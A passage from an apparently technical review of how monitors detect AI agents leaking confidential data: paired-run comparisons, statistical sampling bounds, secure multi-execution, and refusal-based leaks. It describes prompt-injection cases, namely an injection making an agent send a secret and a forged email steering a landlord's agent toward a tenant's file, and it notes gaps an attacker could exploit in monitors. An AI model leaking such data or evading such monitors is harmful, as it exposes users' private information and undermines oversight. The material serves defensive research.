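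The researchers removed an initial finding of a leak because the policy was about which slots the assistant offered, and it had offered exactly the same slots in both conditions. The analysis program had been counting a word whose use happened to differ between the conditions.

A live monitor can make the comparison for a single request. Before the assistant sends its proposal, software replaces "confidential interview" with "ordinary meeting" in a copy of the calendar and runs the assistant again. If the proposal changes, the confidential detail may have affected it. AttriGuard reruns agents in a similar way, but it varies outside text rather than the user's confidential information.

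Clarkson and Schneider prove that any k-safety hyperproperty of a program is equivalent to an ordinary safety property of k copies of the program running side by side. A pair of runs is therefore enough, because a monitor of two copies can treat "both copies offer the same slots" as a rule about one combined run.

A monitor needs an actual second run to compare with the first. When Xu told monitors to imagine what would have happened with different data and compare that with the record, they averaged 50.4 percent. The value they imagined matched the real one in only 1.2 percent of cases, mostly because they repeated the value they had already seen. Giving them an actual second run raised the average to 65.8 percent, and also telling them exactly how to compare the two runs raised it to 90.0 percent.

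These instructions didn't work equally well for every problem. Xu also tested whether monitors could tell that an assistant was agreeing with whatever opinion the user expressed. Given two runs and a rule for comparing them, the monitors averaged 83.9 percent, but scores ranged from 50 to 100 across models. GPT-4o mini, which had scored in the high nineties on leaked data, did no better than chance on this test.

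### When the agent varies by chance

An agent may offer slot 10 in one run and slot 11 in the next at random, so two different offers don't prove that the interview mattered. For such agents, Pandey and colleagues replace the condition on pairs with a condition on probabilities. For the same request and the same free slots, the probability of each offer must be the same whatever the hidden reason is. No finite number of runs can show with certainty whether an agent meets this condition.

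Xu proves that the number of runs needed to detect a difference of ε in probability grows with 1/ε². Suppose the assistant offers slot 11 in 50 percent of ordinary weeks and 60 percent of weeks with an interview. An auditor would need almost 400 runs of each kind of week for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. Halving the difference would require about four times as many. An offline audit could include that many runs, but doing them before every message would be too slow and expensive.

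The monitor also has to identify which part of the output to compare. In one of Xu's tests, the assistant gave the customer the detail she had asked for and mentioned another in passing, and either detail could have leaked.

| What the monitor compared | Leaks caught in the requested detail | Leaks caught in the passing remark | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the requested detail | 99.7% | 1.4% | 0.9% |
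| The whole response | 100.0% | 90.4% | 75.7% |

A monitor that compares only the slots the scheduling assistant offers would miss a more formal sign-off when there is an interview, while one that compares every word would flag harmless changes in phrasing. Xu's analysis suggests comparing meanings rather than wording, because the meaning of an answer varies less by chance. But somebody still has to list the kinds of meaning to compare, and an attacker can look for one that isn't on the list.

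Some tasks also require the agent to reveal something about a secret. *Relative security* is one way to decide whether it reveals more than the task requires. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) compares pairs of the agent's runs with pairs of runs of a reference system. Suppose the task is to check a guess at a secret. The reference system reports whether the guess is right, but an injection makes the agent also send the secret. For two secrets that both differ from the guess, the reference system gives the same answer, while the agent sends two different messages. The injection has therefore added a leak that the task didn't require.

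### Keeping the secret out of the input

Developers can also prevent hidden dependence. The scheduling assistant could receive a calendar that shows only which slots are free or busy, and write its proposal from that. Its choice couldn't depend on the interview, because nothing in its input would mention one. Pandey and colleagues note that this avoids their impossibility result because it changes what the agent sees, not what a monitor checks.

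*Noninterference Through Secure Multi-Execution* (Devriese and Piessens, 2010) develops a general version of this for ordinary programs. The method runs the program once for each level of secrecy. The public run gets a blank or default value in place of every secret input, and only this run may produce public output. The secret run gets all the inputs, but only its secret output is used.

One of their examples is a script on a webmail page that copies the text of a user's email into the address of an image, which sends the text to an outside server. The script also adds a 1 or a 0 to the address, depending on whether the email contains "abc". In the public run, the script doesn't receive the email, so the address contains no information about it. The method stops both the copied text and the leak through the added digit, without having to tell them apart.

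Devriese and Piessens prove that every simple deterministic program satisfies noninterference when run this way. They also prove that if such a program already satisfied a strict version of noninterference, its inputs and outputs stay the same in any run that finishes. The first result should largely carry over to language models, since a model can't use a secret it never receives. The second doesn't carry over directly, because a model may answer differently each time.

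The extra runs take time and memory, and Algehed and Flanagan (2020) prove in *Transparent IFC Enforcement* that this is hard to avoid. Any method that secures every program and leaves already secure programs unchanged is equivalent to running the program several times, up to a polynomial factor in running time. If the method also treats the program as a black box, its running time grows exponentially with the number of people whose information it has to keep apart. Ten people, for example, can form 1,024 groups, each of which may be entitled to a different combination of information.

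A scheduling assistant needs much less than this, because it can write the proposal in a single run with the restricted calendar. The larger drawback may be that the proposal is less useful. If the interview is likely to overrun, an assistant that knew about it could leave the next slot empty. The user could get the same result by marking that slot as busy, so the assistant would avoid it without learning why.

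The restriction also has to cover everything the assistant reads. If its memory contains a note about the interview, hiding the calendar entry isn't enough.

### Leaks through refusals

A monitor can create a hidden flow of information when it refuses an action. Suppose a forged email leads the landlord's agent to request a file about a tenant's rent arrears. The monitor refuses, and the agent receives none of the file's contents. But the refusal message is "permission denied" rather than "no such file", which reveals that the file exists. If the agent then tells an outsider that there is a file about the tenant's arrears, it has leaked information without reading any protected data.

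Chinaei (2026) points out in *Causality Laundering* that tracking data flow alone misses this leak, because the refused call returned no data to label and left no path from the file to the message. One refusal reveals little, but an attacker who gets the agent to try many files can learn which ones exist and how the company protects them.

Chinaei's remedy, the Agentic Reference Monitor (ARM), keeps a graph of tool calls, the data they return, and any refusals. ARM links each refusal to the agent's next tool call and blocks that call without checking whether the refusal influenced it, so it can also block harmless calls. If the landlord's agent is refused one file and then asks for the right one, ARM may block the second request. Like the monitor that forbids all messages after a program has read a file, ARM enforces a stricter rule than necessary because it sees only one run.

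Chinaei also expects ARM to miss some leaks in which the agent waits several steps before using what it learned. But the published algorithm seems to block too much. It treats a blocked call as a new refusal, so it would block every later call in the session.

Chinaei tested ARM on three constructed scenarios, one of which involved a refusal. ARM blocked all three attacks, and a simpler check that only looked for each value in the session's history missed all three. The tests didn't include a language model, measure false alarms, or compare ARM with a full information-flow system such as FIDES, which might have blocked the outgoing message simply because the agent had read the forged email.

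In the landlord's example, giving the same refusal whether or not a file exists would remove the signal. The agent would receive identical text either way, so its next message couldn't depend on whether the file exists.
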